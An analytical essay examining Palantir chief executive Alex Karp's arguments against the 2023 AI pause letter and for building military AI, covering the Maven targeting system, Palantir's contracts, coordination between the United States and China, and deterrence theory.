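# Alex Karp's case for military AI and against pausing AI development

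## Karp, Palantir and its military AI business

Alex Karp is the co-founder and chief executive of Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and businesses. Since April 2023 he has publicly argued that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous, that the West's adversaries will build it whatever the West does, and that the United States should therefore not halt its development or keep it out of weapons. He made this case in a New York Times essay, "Our Oppenheimer Moment" (July 2023), in a written statement to a US Senate forum that December, and in a book with Nicholas Zamiska, *The Technological Republic* (February 2025). Palantir earns more than half of its revenue from governments, and its best-known military product helps officers find and strike targets.

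Karp is an unusual defence executive, with a doctorate in social theory ("German philosophy", as he describes it) and no engineering background. In *The leading light in Kyiv's fight against war crimes*, a Telegraph profile of April 2023, he told Wright that he was "clearly left of centre" and came from a family that seemed to do little but protest against the defence and intelligence services. He called himself an economic progressive and defended Britain's National Health Service, a Palantir customer, against the scorn of his co-founder Peter Thiel, an investor and Donald Trump supporter. The two met at Stanford, and Thiel later asked Karp to run Palantir because he thought Karp could explain its work to laymen.

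PayPal, the payments firm Thiel had co-founded, used algorithms to catch fraud, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 he wondered whether similar ones could find terrorists. He founded Palantir in 2003 with Karp and three others to pursue the idea. In-Q-Tel, the Central Intelligence Agency's non-profit venture capital arm, invested, and the company built its first software for American counterterrorism investigators. Businesses later used the software too, including JP Morgan to spot rogue traders and Airbus to fix manufacturing problems. Palantir does no business with countries it considers adversaries of the United States, such as Russia and China. At the end of 2025 it had 954 customers and 4,429 full-time employees, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator.

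### How the software works

Large organisations tend to keep their data in many systems with incompatible formats. Palantir's software joins the customer's own data and links each record to the thing it describes, such as a truck, a patient or a bridge. Palantir calls the resulting map the Ontology. The map also includes the actions a user may take, so someone who spots a problem can respond on the same screen.

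Maven Smart System, the intelligence and targeting platform that Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, is the clearest military example. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. Suppose an analyst is looking for a missile launcher. The system first combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. The version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. A computer-vision model, trained to recognise objects in images, then scans the video and draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a launcher. The analyst confirms or rejects the label. If the analyst confirms it, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target,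 which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same feeds.

Palantir's platforms also keep audit logs, so an authorised person can later trace what users did. These controls are for the customer to use. Wright reports that Palantir answers privacy campaigners by saying it does not police how clients use its products.

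The system mainly saves time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, recalled that his people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. With about 20 people, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what CSIS thinks possible without it.

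Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has made a larger claim. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, quotes him as saying that 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks to plan, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is about fourteen seconds a strike. Other people may well have checked the targets beforehand, but at that pace the planner's own review could consist of a single click. All of these figures measure speed or staffing, not how often the system or the person checking it is wrong.

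There is little public evidence on Maven's accuracy, and what exists does not favour the system. Shabibi's investigation for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), found no evidence that Maven's targeting had reduced civilian harm or made strikes more accurate, though the rise in the headline would not by itself show that AI was the cause. In February 2026 a US airstrike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, and Sankar denies in general that AI picks the targets. Even if both are right, the human review could have failed. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry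 by late October, so outsiders could not tell at which step the error arose.

### AIP and the companies behind its models

In 2023 Palantir added large language models to its software through a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). These AI systems are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write and reason in ordinary language. Karp announced AIP in a letter on 7 April 2023, according to a Barron's report carried in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir CEO comments on applying AI to warfare*. The month before, an open letter had called for a pause in training more powerful models. Some customers were to get a first version of AIP in May, Fortune (2023) reported, and Karp was already calling it "a weapon that will allow you to win".

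AIP converts the objects in a customer's Ontology into a form that a language model can read, and the permitted actions into tools that the model can call. The customer decides what the model may see and where a person has to approve the next step. An April 2023 demonstration, described by The Stack, used an illustrative scenario to show planned features. In it, an operator typed requests to a chatbot, which sent a drone to look at the enemy, drew up alternative ways to attack and arranged to jam the enemy's radio links. Since then Palantir has built AIP into Maven, where it offers assistants that answer questions about uploaded documents and incoming detections. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but no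 published test supports the figure.

Other companies supply the language models that AIP uses. McKay's *Palantir Announces Artificial Intelligence Platform for Enterprise and Military Use* named OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's BERT as examples at the launch, and Palantir still describes AIP as a secure connection to third-party models. The company lists its reliance on outside technology that "may be difficult to replace" among its business risks. It depends on the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

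That dependence was narrowest on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put a model there, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024, and its model Claude supplied Maven's language abilities. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits on military use, and Pentagon contractors had to remove Claude from their military products. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called relying on one model a mistake. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago" and that Maven's users had access to OpenAI's and xAI's models. Sankar said in October that the Pentagon was also using Google's models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run,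 and that the change had not affected operations.

Both men had reasons to call the move painless, and neither gave measurements. But the episode suggests that Palantir can replace one supplier within months. It would still need suppliers, since other companies train the open-weight models too. A pause in training would have affected Palantir through those suppliers, because its customers would have kept the models they had and waited longer for better ones.

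### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven, the programme that secured Palantir's place there, in April 2017 to bring AI to its intelligence work, starting with drone footage. Drones had recorded more video during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. Google was an early partner and supplied some of the technology. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw from the project, and that June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Palantir joined soon afterwards and has been the main industry partner since. Karp criticised Google for leaving, and he went on to complain often about engineers who refuse military work.

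Maven has since expanded beyond image labelling into a set of AI efforts, and Maven Smart System is the platform on which officers see and use the results. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a plan to extend the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces by region or function. By May 2025 it reportedly had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

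On 9 March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, wrote in a memo that Maven Smart System would become a "program of record", which gives it its own place in the Pentagon's budget and signals long-term funding. The budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion battle-management platform, the Joint Fires Network. The Pentagon wants the two to help link the sensors and weapons of every service, and of allies, into one network, but that network is still some way off. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort and had not set concrete goals for tracking its progress.

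### Contracts and revenue

News reports on Palantir's contracts often lead with the ceiling, the most that a customer may order, which can be far more than the customer has committed. The Pentagon's Maven contract of May 2024 had a ceiling of $480 million. A year later the Pentagon added $795 million, bringing the ceiling to $1.275 billion. OrangeSlices AI's *US Army awards $795M Mod to Palantir contract* reprints the notice of the increase, and DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) explains that the Pentagon made it because its leaders expected a surge of demand from military users. By mid-2026, HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, showed only $328.9 million obligated under the contract, about a quarter of the ceiling.

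The gap may be wider for the largest figure associated with Palantir. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026), a Military.com article, describes a 2025 agreement that lets the Army consolidate its data and software systems with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion over a decade. At the end of 2025, Palantir put the remaining value of all its government contracts worldwide at $4.4 billion. It also warns investors that it has not historically collected the full value of its contracts, many of which customers can cancel at will.

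Palantir kept winning military contracts in 2026, including for work well beyond Maven. TITAN, the Army's Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, is a vehicle-mounted station that collects data for soldiers firing at distant targets. Giangreco (2026), in *US Army awards $192M to Palantir, Anduril for TITAN production*, reports that the Army has ordered eight production units to join nine prototypes. Terrill (2026), in *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*, covers a contract to track ammunition. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, describes a memo that orders agencies to find uses for Palantir's software. The memo omits the justifications required for buying without competition. The 2024 Maven contract had drawn one bid. Abroad, Ukraine's army has used the software against Russian tanks and artillery, and Poland bought Maven in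 November, as Weeks (2026) reports in *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*.

| Date | Product or contract | Amount | What the amount means | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | Targeting software in Ukraine | – | – | Wright |
| 7 April 2023 | AIP announced; first customers in May | – | – | Business and Human Rights Resource Centre; Fortune |
| March 2024 | TITAN: Army picks Palantir as prime contractor | – | – | Giangreco |
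| May 2024 | Maven Smart System, five years | $480 million | Ceiling | HigherGov |
| 20 May 2025 | Increase to the Maven contract | $795 million | Addition to ceiling | OrangeSlices AI |
| 2025 | Army enterprise agreement, ten years | $10 billion | Ceiling | *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* |
| August 2026 | Pentagon work without competition | $244 million | Ceiling | Wakeman |
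| September 2026 | TITAN production | $127 million | Palantir's part of a $192 million award | Giangreco |
| September 2026 | Army ammunition management | $48.1 million | Award | Terrill |
| 27 November 2026 | Maven for Poland, five years | About $300 million | Contract value | Weeks |

Palantir took in $4.5 billion in 2025, 54% of it from government customers. In 2023, when the company launched AIP and Karp first argued against a pause, government customers accounted for about 55% of its $2.2 billion in revenue. Government revenue roughly doubled over those two years, from about $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion, but commercial revenue grew about as fast, so Palantir did not become more dependent on governments as its AI business grew. The government figures include health services and other civilian agencies, so military revenue is smaller.

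## The argument against pausing AI

On 22 March 2023, two weeks before Palantir announced AIP, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological threats to humanity, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the labs did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

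The labs were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules with outside experts, and independent auditors would then check that the labs were following the rules. The signatories said they did not want to pause AI development in general. Anyone could have kept using GPT-4 and weaker models or making them more reliable. The letter does not mention weapons or explain how anyone would confirm that a lab in another country had stopped. The signatories did ask for oversight of large pools of computing power, and such a check would probably have to start there.

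### Karp's premises

Karp rejected the proposal in Wright's interview of 22 April 2023 and filled in his reasons over the rest of the year. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI is dangerous. Karp agreed with the signatories, Wright reports, that it might pose profound risks to humanity. In "Our Oppenheimer Moment", Karp (2023) called such concerns "not unjustified".
2. The West's adversaries will develop it whatever the West does. "They will proceed," he wrote in the same essay.
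3. The West is ahead and would lose its lead by stopping. In June 2023, in the BBC's *Stay ahead in AI race, tech boss urges West*, he put the choice as "do we stay ahead or do we cede the lead?"
4. The United States, China and Russia cannot agree to stop together. He told Wright that this was because they "don't share the same economic or political interests".
5. A pause is therefore worse than carrying on. That December Karp (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, told senators that pausing would be unwise, given the adversaries, and also "impossible".

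Karp made the remark about coordination while describing a world that was growing "more disjointed", and was not talking about the letter in particular. But his argument against a pause depends on that remark, because without it the other premises count only against the West stopping alone.

His opposition also depends on the West having adversaries. If it had none, he told Wright, "I'd be the first person arguing for a pause", and he might even try to make sure that nobody built the technology, which would go well beyond a six-month pause.

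Karp has since said much the same, though the date is uncertain. gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026), dated 13 March, quotes him as "very in favor of pausing this technology completely" if there were no adversaries. This source is weak because it is an AI-generated article relaying a post on X, which it dates to May 2025. Mathews' *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (2026), also from that week in March, is a more reliable source and draws on her interview with him about military uses of AI. He applied the same condition to legal limits, telling her that he would favour "very heavy" constraints if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build such products.

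Karp's sentence about completely pausing AI reappeared in Chinese on 13 September 2026, in Sina Finance's *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026) ("Palantir CEO says pausing AI is like letting adversaries win"). It is probably an old clip, since the wording matches the March version and the personal account that posted it did not say where or when Karp was speaking. The timing made it look like a reply to American lab leaders, who were by then calling for a slowdown.

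One passage in the Senate statement is hard to reconcile with the rest of this argument. In it, Karp urged the United States to seize its lead in military AI "independent of the behavior of America's adversaries", because AI would make its forces readier and more effective. He may only have meant that Washington should not wait to react to each Chinese move. Taken literally, though, the passage gives a reason to build military AI even if every rival stopped.

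### How much would a pause cost?

"They will proceed" is a good objection to a pause by the West alone, but the signatories had asked for a pause that covered everybody and that outsiders could check. Karp's best reply is that the signatories offered no way to check compliance. The labs most likely to listen were also American and British, so a call for a universal pause could easily have led to a pause only in the West.

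Even then, the harm from a pause would have depended on how much ground rivals could gain in six months. Karp gave no estimate. He told Wright that large language models are "much harder to build and to wield in authoritarian contexts", which gave the West a structural advantage. If he was right, the West could have paused briefly with fairly little risk. Karp concluded instead that it should "triple down". That makes sense if the aim is the widest possible lead, but it gives little reason to think that a six-month pause would have been fatal.

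China's progress since then counts against his claim about authoritarian countries. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Factors other than the political system also affect this gap. American export controls slow Chinese labs by keeping the best chips from them, while the labs can speed up by training on the outputs of American models. Still, if authoritarian rule made these models much harder to build, the gap would probably be bigger.

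If the lead is three months, American labs that paused alone for six could well lose it, though they might not if Chinese labs rely so heavily on American models that they would slow down too. Karp's claim that a one-sided pause would end the West's lead is therefore stronger now than when he made it, even though the same figure weakens his explanation of the lead.

### From language models to weapons

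Karp also changes the subject partway through the Times essay. He starts with the letter's question of whether to halt "the most advanced forms of artificial intelligence". He describes GPT-4 working out how to stack nine eggs, a laptop and a nail, admits that even the builders of such models do not know how they work, and cites a warning in Time magazine that a too-powerful AI would kill everyone on Earth. But when he explains why such fears are "not unjustified", he names the danger that AI software could be used to deploy lethal weapons. He then warns that hesitation over "military applications" will be punished, and criticises engineers at Google and Microsoft who objected to defence contracts.

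Whether to build military AI and whether to pause AI development are separate questions. Someone could support the pause and still write targeting software for the Marines using existing models, or refuse all military work and still train the largest model they can afford. The fear expressed in Time magazine was of losing control of a very capable system, and such a system doesn't become controllable because an adversary is building one too.

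Karp could answer that general models end up in military systems, so freezing general models eventually slows military AI. Claude's later use in Maven bears this out. But a six-month halt to training would only have delayed the next improvement.

### An illustration with payoffs

The invented numbers below illustrate how much depends on coordination. They rate how good each outcome is for the United States, where higher is better. A rival faces the same choice with the same payoffs.

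| Outcome | Payoff if winning the race matters most | Payoff if the shared danger matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The United States races, the rival pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| The United States pauses, the rival races | 1 | 1 |

If winning matters most, the United States and its rival face a prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing if the rival pauses, and 2 by racing and 1 by pausing if the rival races. Racing is better in both cases. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paused.

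Now suppose that the shared danger matters most. The United States still does better by racing if the rival races, but it does better by pausing if the rival pauses (4 against 3). The decision then depends on the probability *p* that the rival pauses. On average, pausing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better when *p* is more than one half, though other payoffs would give a different threshold.

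Karp's statements leave unclear whether he would prefer American dominance in AI to a pause by both sides. In 2025, according to UnHerd, he said that "the chance of world survival goes up" as America becomes more dominant in AI, which suggests that he would rather win. That June, according to OODA Loop's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous*, he said that "either we win or China will win". This leaves out the possibility that both lose, which worried the signatories most. But he would stop the technology altogether in a friendlier world, so he seems to think that its danger outweighs its benefits.

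Whichever column is Karp's, a joint pause beats a joint race, by 3 to 2 or by 4 to 2. If each side could check on the other and resume as soon as it caught cheating, neither would have to gamble on *p*, and a cheater would gain little. Karp's conclusion follows only if no such arrangement is possible.

### Is coordination impossible?

Karp's stated reason, that the great powers have different economic and political interests, is not enough to support his case against a pause. The United States and the Soviet Union had less in common than the United States and China do now. But in 1987 their shared interest in avoiding nuclear war was enough for them to agree to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

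Karp could also cite history in reply. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. That treaty failed where others held because compliance was harder to check. An AI pause would fall somewhere between the two. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an inspector would also have to find out whether the chips inside were training a new model or running an old one.

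By 2026 many lab employees had come to agree with Karp about part of the problem. That July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, reprinted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, so that a slowdown would be possible if it became necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request.

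The signatories shared Karp's view of what happens when one side stops, but drew the opposite lesson from it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that because nobody would stop alone, "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Karp treats the lack of tools as a permanent fact about world politics, while the signatories see it as unfinished work. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted that work to start at once because many experts thought AI might begin improving itself rapidly within two years. If the work takes longer than that, Karp could be right in practice even though his reason was wrong.

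The U.S. and Chinese governments have taken a small step toward coordinating on AI. Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Washington had announced talks with Beijing on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. In November Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Talks can fail, and unspecified guardrails are far from a verified limit on training. But it is hard to argue that the two governments cannot coordinate on AI at all when they are setting up the means to do so. Russia, the third country Karp named, was not part of these talks. It may not need to be at first, since a pause has to include only the countries able to train frontier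 models.

The argument may also help to make itself true. Karp told the BBC that other countries, and adversaries above all, "cannot afford for us to have this advantage". By his own account, then, the American lead is one reason they are racing. If Washington concludes that agreement is impossible and widens its lead, Beijing has more reason to hurry and less to negotiate. Karp would say that rivals were going to race anyway, and they may well have been. But he cannot cite their fear of an American lead as proof that nothing America does affects their choice.

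### The attacks on motive

Karp has also questioned why people want a pause, telling the BBC in 2023 that only those with "no products" did. As stated, this was false. The signatories listed in The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* include Emad Mostaque, co-founder of Stability AI, whose image generator Stable Diffusion was already in wide use. A weaker version of the claim is more plausible, since OpenAI had the best language model and a pause would have given some of the signatories time to catch up. Even that version has been hard to defend since 2026, because the employees' letter carries the names of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose companies sell some of the most capable models in the world.

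The suspicion of self-interest also applies to opponents of a pause. Fortune (2023) observed that Karp and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, both rejected a pause and had "skin in the game". Karp acknowledged in the Times essay that Palantir had a stake in the debate, and he had announced AIP only two weeks before he spoke to Wright. These interests do not make Karp wrong about China or the signatories wrong about the danger.

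Karp also charges that attempts to rein in language models "may be driven by a distrust of the public" among Silicon Valley's elites. He offered no evidence for this, and the signatories had written that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". He is partly right, because they wanted experts, auditors and regulators, rather than the public, to decide when a model was safe. But the closer partnership between the state and technology companies that he proposes in the essay does not give ordinary people any more say. In September 2026 he also told CNBC that he was not angry with politicians on the far left and far right who opposed AI, because they were following public sentiment, which, if true, means that the wish to hold AI back was no longer confined to an elite.

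### Palantir's answer to the 2026 slowdown calls

That interview was also Karp's fullest response to the lab leaders. Amodei had called for a slowdown earlier in the month, and the heads of other labs had backed him. Novak (2026), in *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*, reports that Karp did not use China as his argument when the hosts raised the labs' warnings. He said the debate was not really about regulation. In his view, the labs had absorbed confidential data from their business customers and faced ruinous lawsuits over it: "Every single one of my clients is going to sue." He thought the labs wanted the government to nationalise them, perhaps by taking half of each company in return for protection.

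Karp cited no request for nationalisation from any lab. He said business people often lead listeners to a conclusion instead of saying what they want, a theory that no denial could disprove. It also does little to explain why more than a thousand employees signed in July, since many of them presumably own shares that, by Karp's own reckoning, would collapse in value if the state stepped in.

Karp was more convincing about responsibility. He argued that no other industry could announce that its product might cause a catastrophe and then leave the matter to regulators: "Okay, you've disclosed this. What are you doing about it?" The labs usually answer that if one company holds back alone, less careful competitors will overtake it. Karp can't easily dismiss that answer, because he makes the same argument on behalf of the United States. He could still insist that the labs spend more on safety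 without slowing down, and many signers of the July letter would agree with him.

The same week, Palantir's Shyam Sankar dismissed AI "doomerism", the belief that AI may destroy humanity, as a science-fiction fantasy of Silicon Valley (Bolt, 2026, *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy*). This is a simpler case against a pause than Karp's, because if the danger is imaginary, there is no reason to pause even without adversaries. But it contradicts the premise Karp started from in 2023, when he wrote that such fears were "not unjustified".

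## The argument for building AI weapons

Karp's case for putting AI into American weapons quickly, with Silicon Valley's help, starts from deterrence. In the Times essay, he wrote that the conditions for a durable peace "often come only from a credible threat of war". He relied on Thomas Schelling, an American economist who applied game theory to nuclear strategy and wrote in the 1960s that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". In this view, an army that can do great harm may never have to, because an opponent who expects the harm will back down or not attack.

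Karp then argues that hard power in this century "will be built on software", so the country with the best software can make the most convincing threats. The engineers who could write it mostly work in Silicon Valley, and many of them are willing to build advertising software but not software for the Marines. Karp thinks they owe a debt to the country that made their fortunes possible. He wants them to work with the state as physicists did after 1939, when Albert Einstein wrote to urge President Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb.

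### What the book adds

Karp and his co-author Zamiska reuse much of the essay in *The Technological Republic*, and an excerpt in Semafor shows that some passages are word for word the same. The book's main addition is a call for a new Manhattan Project, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, which Hartung (2025) quotes in *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty*. The project would aim to "retain exclusive control of the most sophisticated forms of AI for the battlefield", meaning targeting systems and swarms of drones and robots. In another excerpt, Karp and Zamiska write that the atomic age is ending and that aircraft carriers and fighter jets will become "accessories to software".

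In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Alex Karp's War for the West*, they also write that an ethical society's weapon will deter only if it is "far more powerful" than the enemy's. This is a stronger requirement than the essay's, which was "an advantage" over adversaries.

In *The Technological Republic*, Karp and Zamiska recall that for a time after the Second World War, Santa Clara County, California, produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. They trace Silicon Valley's later estrangement from the government to the 1960s and 1970s. Critics in those decades, they argue, rightly began to dismantle a system of privilege but put no shared national identity in its place, and the consumer market filled the gap. Borrowing from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they add that governments lose legitimacy when they fail to deliver what they have promised, and they conclude that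 the public will forgive a decadent elite only if it provides growth and security.

### One percent of the defence budget

Karp's evidence that Washington neglects AI is that the Pentagon requested only $1.8 billion for it in 2024. His Senate statement compared this with the department's $842 billion budget, and his book with Zamiska compared it with a total defence budget of $886 billion. Either way, the share is about 0.2%. He told the senators it should be 1%, which would have been $8.42 billion, nearly five times as much. The extra $6.6 billion a year would have been three times Palantir's 2023 revenue.

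The $1.8 billion is a narrow count. The news report that Karp and Zamiska cite for it gives a combined figure of more than $3 billion, or about 0.34% of the larger budget, for AI and a related effort to connect all the services' sensors and weapons. A separate budget line for AI also probably leaves out software bought as part of an aircraft or ship. And a small share of the budget does not prove neglect, because software costs much less than military hardware. One new aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion.

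The figure is also out of date. The Pentagon's 2027 request included $2.3 billion for Maven and its companion platform alone, more than its whole AI request for 2024. Its 2026 request included about $13.4 billion for drones and other autonomous systems, more than 1% of a total of roughly $1 trillion. Much of that pays for airframes and hulls, so it is not quite what Karp asked for, but the complaint that the Pentagon spends almost nothing on such weapons is no longer true.

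Money may not have been the main obstacle. Dessauer (2025), a law professor, recounts in a favourable review, *America's Discontent with Democracy*, how Pentagon officials repeatedly rejected the Palantir software that special forces in Afghanistan preferred for detecting explosives, and chose a worse system from a large contractor. Officials began to consider commercial products seriously only after Palantir and SpaceX sued.

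### Oppenheimer's other advice

Karp opens his essay with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and quotes him as saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. Oppenheimer said this in 1954 while explaining why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb. In 1949, weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, he had chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build it. Karp mentions that Oppenheimer lost his security clearance but doesn't mention that this advice was among the charges against him.

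Oppenheimer had also tried to prevent the arms race. In 1946 he drafted much of an American plan under which an international agency would own the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants. Washington toughened the terms before presenting them, the Soviet Union refused, and three years later it had its own bomb. Karp could fairly take this as support for his pessimism about agreements. He could also cite the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who later wrote that Stalin would have pressed on with the hydrogen bomb whatever the Americans did. But Oppenheimer, whom Karp chose as his model, thought that building a weapon and seeking to control it belonged together, and Karp's essay leaves this out.

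The German bomb is a harder case for Karp. Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to Roosevelt because they feared that Hitler would build one first. By 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that it was nowhere near having one. Work in New Mexico continued, and almost nobody left. Einstein later called his letter the "one great mistake in my life", as The New Republic points out, although he also said that the danger of a German bomb had given him some excuse.

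He was right to say so, because in 1939 nobody could have known. China's AI industry is real, so Karp has better grounds for fearing a rival than Einstein did. Once a weapons programme is under way, though, its builders may make the mistake of no longer asking whether the threat that justified it still exists.

Schelling's work also supports Karp's case less than it seems to. In 1961 he and Morton Halperin published a book in favour of arms control, by which they meant military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely and less destructive. He also stressed that a threat works only if the other side believes it will be spared if it complies. He described how two countries that both want peace can still go to war if each fears that the other is about to strike first and that waiting would be fatal.

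AI targeting could make this fear worse. Software that finds mobile missile launchers quickly is useful in a war, but an opponent that thinks it could lose its launchers in an afternoon has a reason to fire its missiles early in a crisis. Schelling's theory therefore supports strong forces, but not every way of strengthening them.

### Can battlefield AI be exclusive?

Karp says adversaries will build these weapons whatever America does. He and Zamiska also want America and its allies to have exclusive control of the best ones. Hartung, a researcher on the arms industry, notes that they never explain how to achieve this. He compares them to the Americans who opposed international control of the atomic bomb after 1945 because they expected to stay ahead permanently. The American monopoly lasted four years and did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin.

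The two claims are consistent only if "exclusive" means a lead that the United States has to keep renewing. If that lead is a few months, as it seems to be for language models, it's hard to see how American weapons would stay "far more powerful". If it is many years, the United States could take the short pause that Karp rejects and still be ahead.

Military systems are more likely than the AI models themselves to give the United States an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. A thief could carry off a language model on a hard drive, but Maven also depends on American satellites, classified data and officers who have practised with it. Drones are easier for other countries to acquire. Karp and Zamiska recommend swarms partly because they cost a fraction of what conventional weapons do, but that means poorer countries can buy them too, and China already makes most of the world's small drones.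 The atomic bomb, by contrast, stayed rare largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are so hard to produce.

AI weapons are also harder than nuclear weapons to demonstrate to an opponent. After Hiroshima nobody doubted what the bomb could do, and there was no defence against it. Outsiders cannot see how good a targeting system is, and a government that explains how its system works helps enemies hide from it. It can show the results in a war, as the United States did when it struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day. That may frighten other countries, but a weapon that has to be used in one war to prevent the next is a poorer deterrent than one that a government can demonstrate in a test.

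AI could still deter in a more modest way, by convincing an attacker that an invasion would fail. If Taiwan's defenders could find and sink landing ships fast enough, Beijing might never send them. This is probably the best version of Karp's argument, and it needs neither exclusive control nor overwhelming superiority. But the defenders would need a great many missiles to hit the targets that software can choose in seconds, so "accessories" is the wrong word for the hardware. Hartung lists earlier technologies that were supposed to guarantee American dominance, from the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam to Ronald Reagan's shield against nuclear missiles. The list is selective, since guided bombs worked well in the 1991 Gulf War, but opponents adapted to those too.

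### The long peace

Karp cites the absence of a world war since 1945 as evidence that fearsome weapons keep the peace. OODA Loop's *American tech companies need to help build AI weaponry* reproduces the opening of a Washington Post article that makes this claim and uses the historian John Lewis Gaddis's name for the period, the "long peace". In the book excerpt, Karp and Zamiska do not credit the bomb alone, writing that the supremacy of American military power "undoubtedly helped".

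That is plausible, especially in Western Europe, where American troops and guarantees protected countries that could not have held off the Soviet Union alone. But the periods of peace do not match the period of American supremacy very well. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, when the United States had an enormous nuclear lead. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and the peace between the superpowers held for the rest of the Cold War. If anything, this suggests that the superpowers were restrained by their ability to destroy each other rather than by one side being far more powerful.

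Eighty years may also be too short to prove much. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who modelled wars between states since 1823, calculated in 2018 that the calm would have to last at least another century before it clearly stood out from chance.

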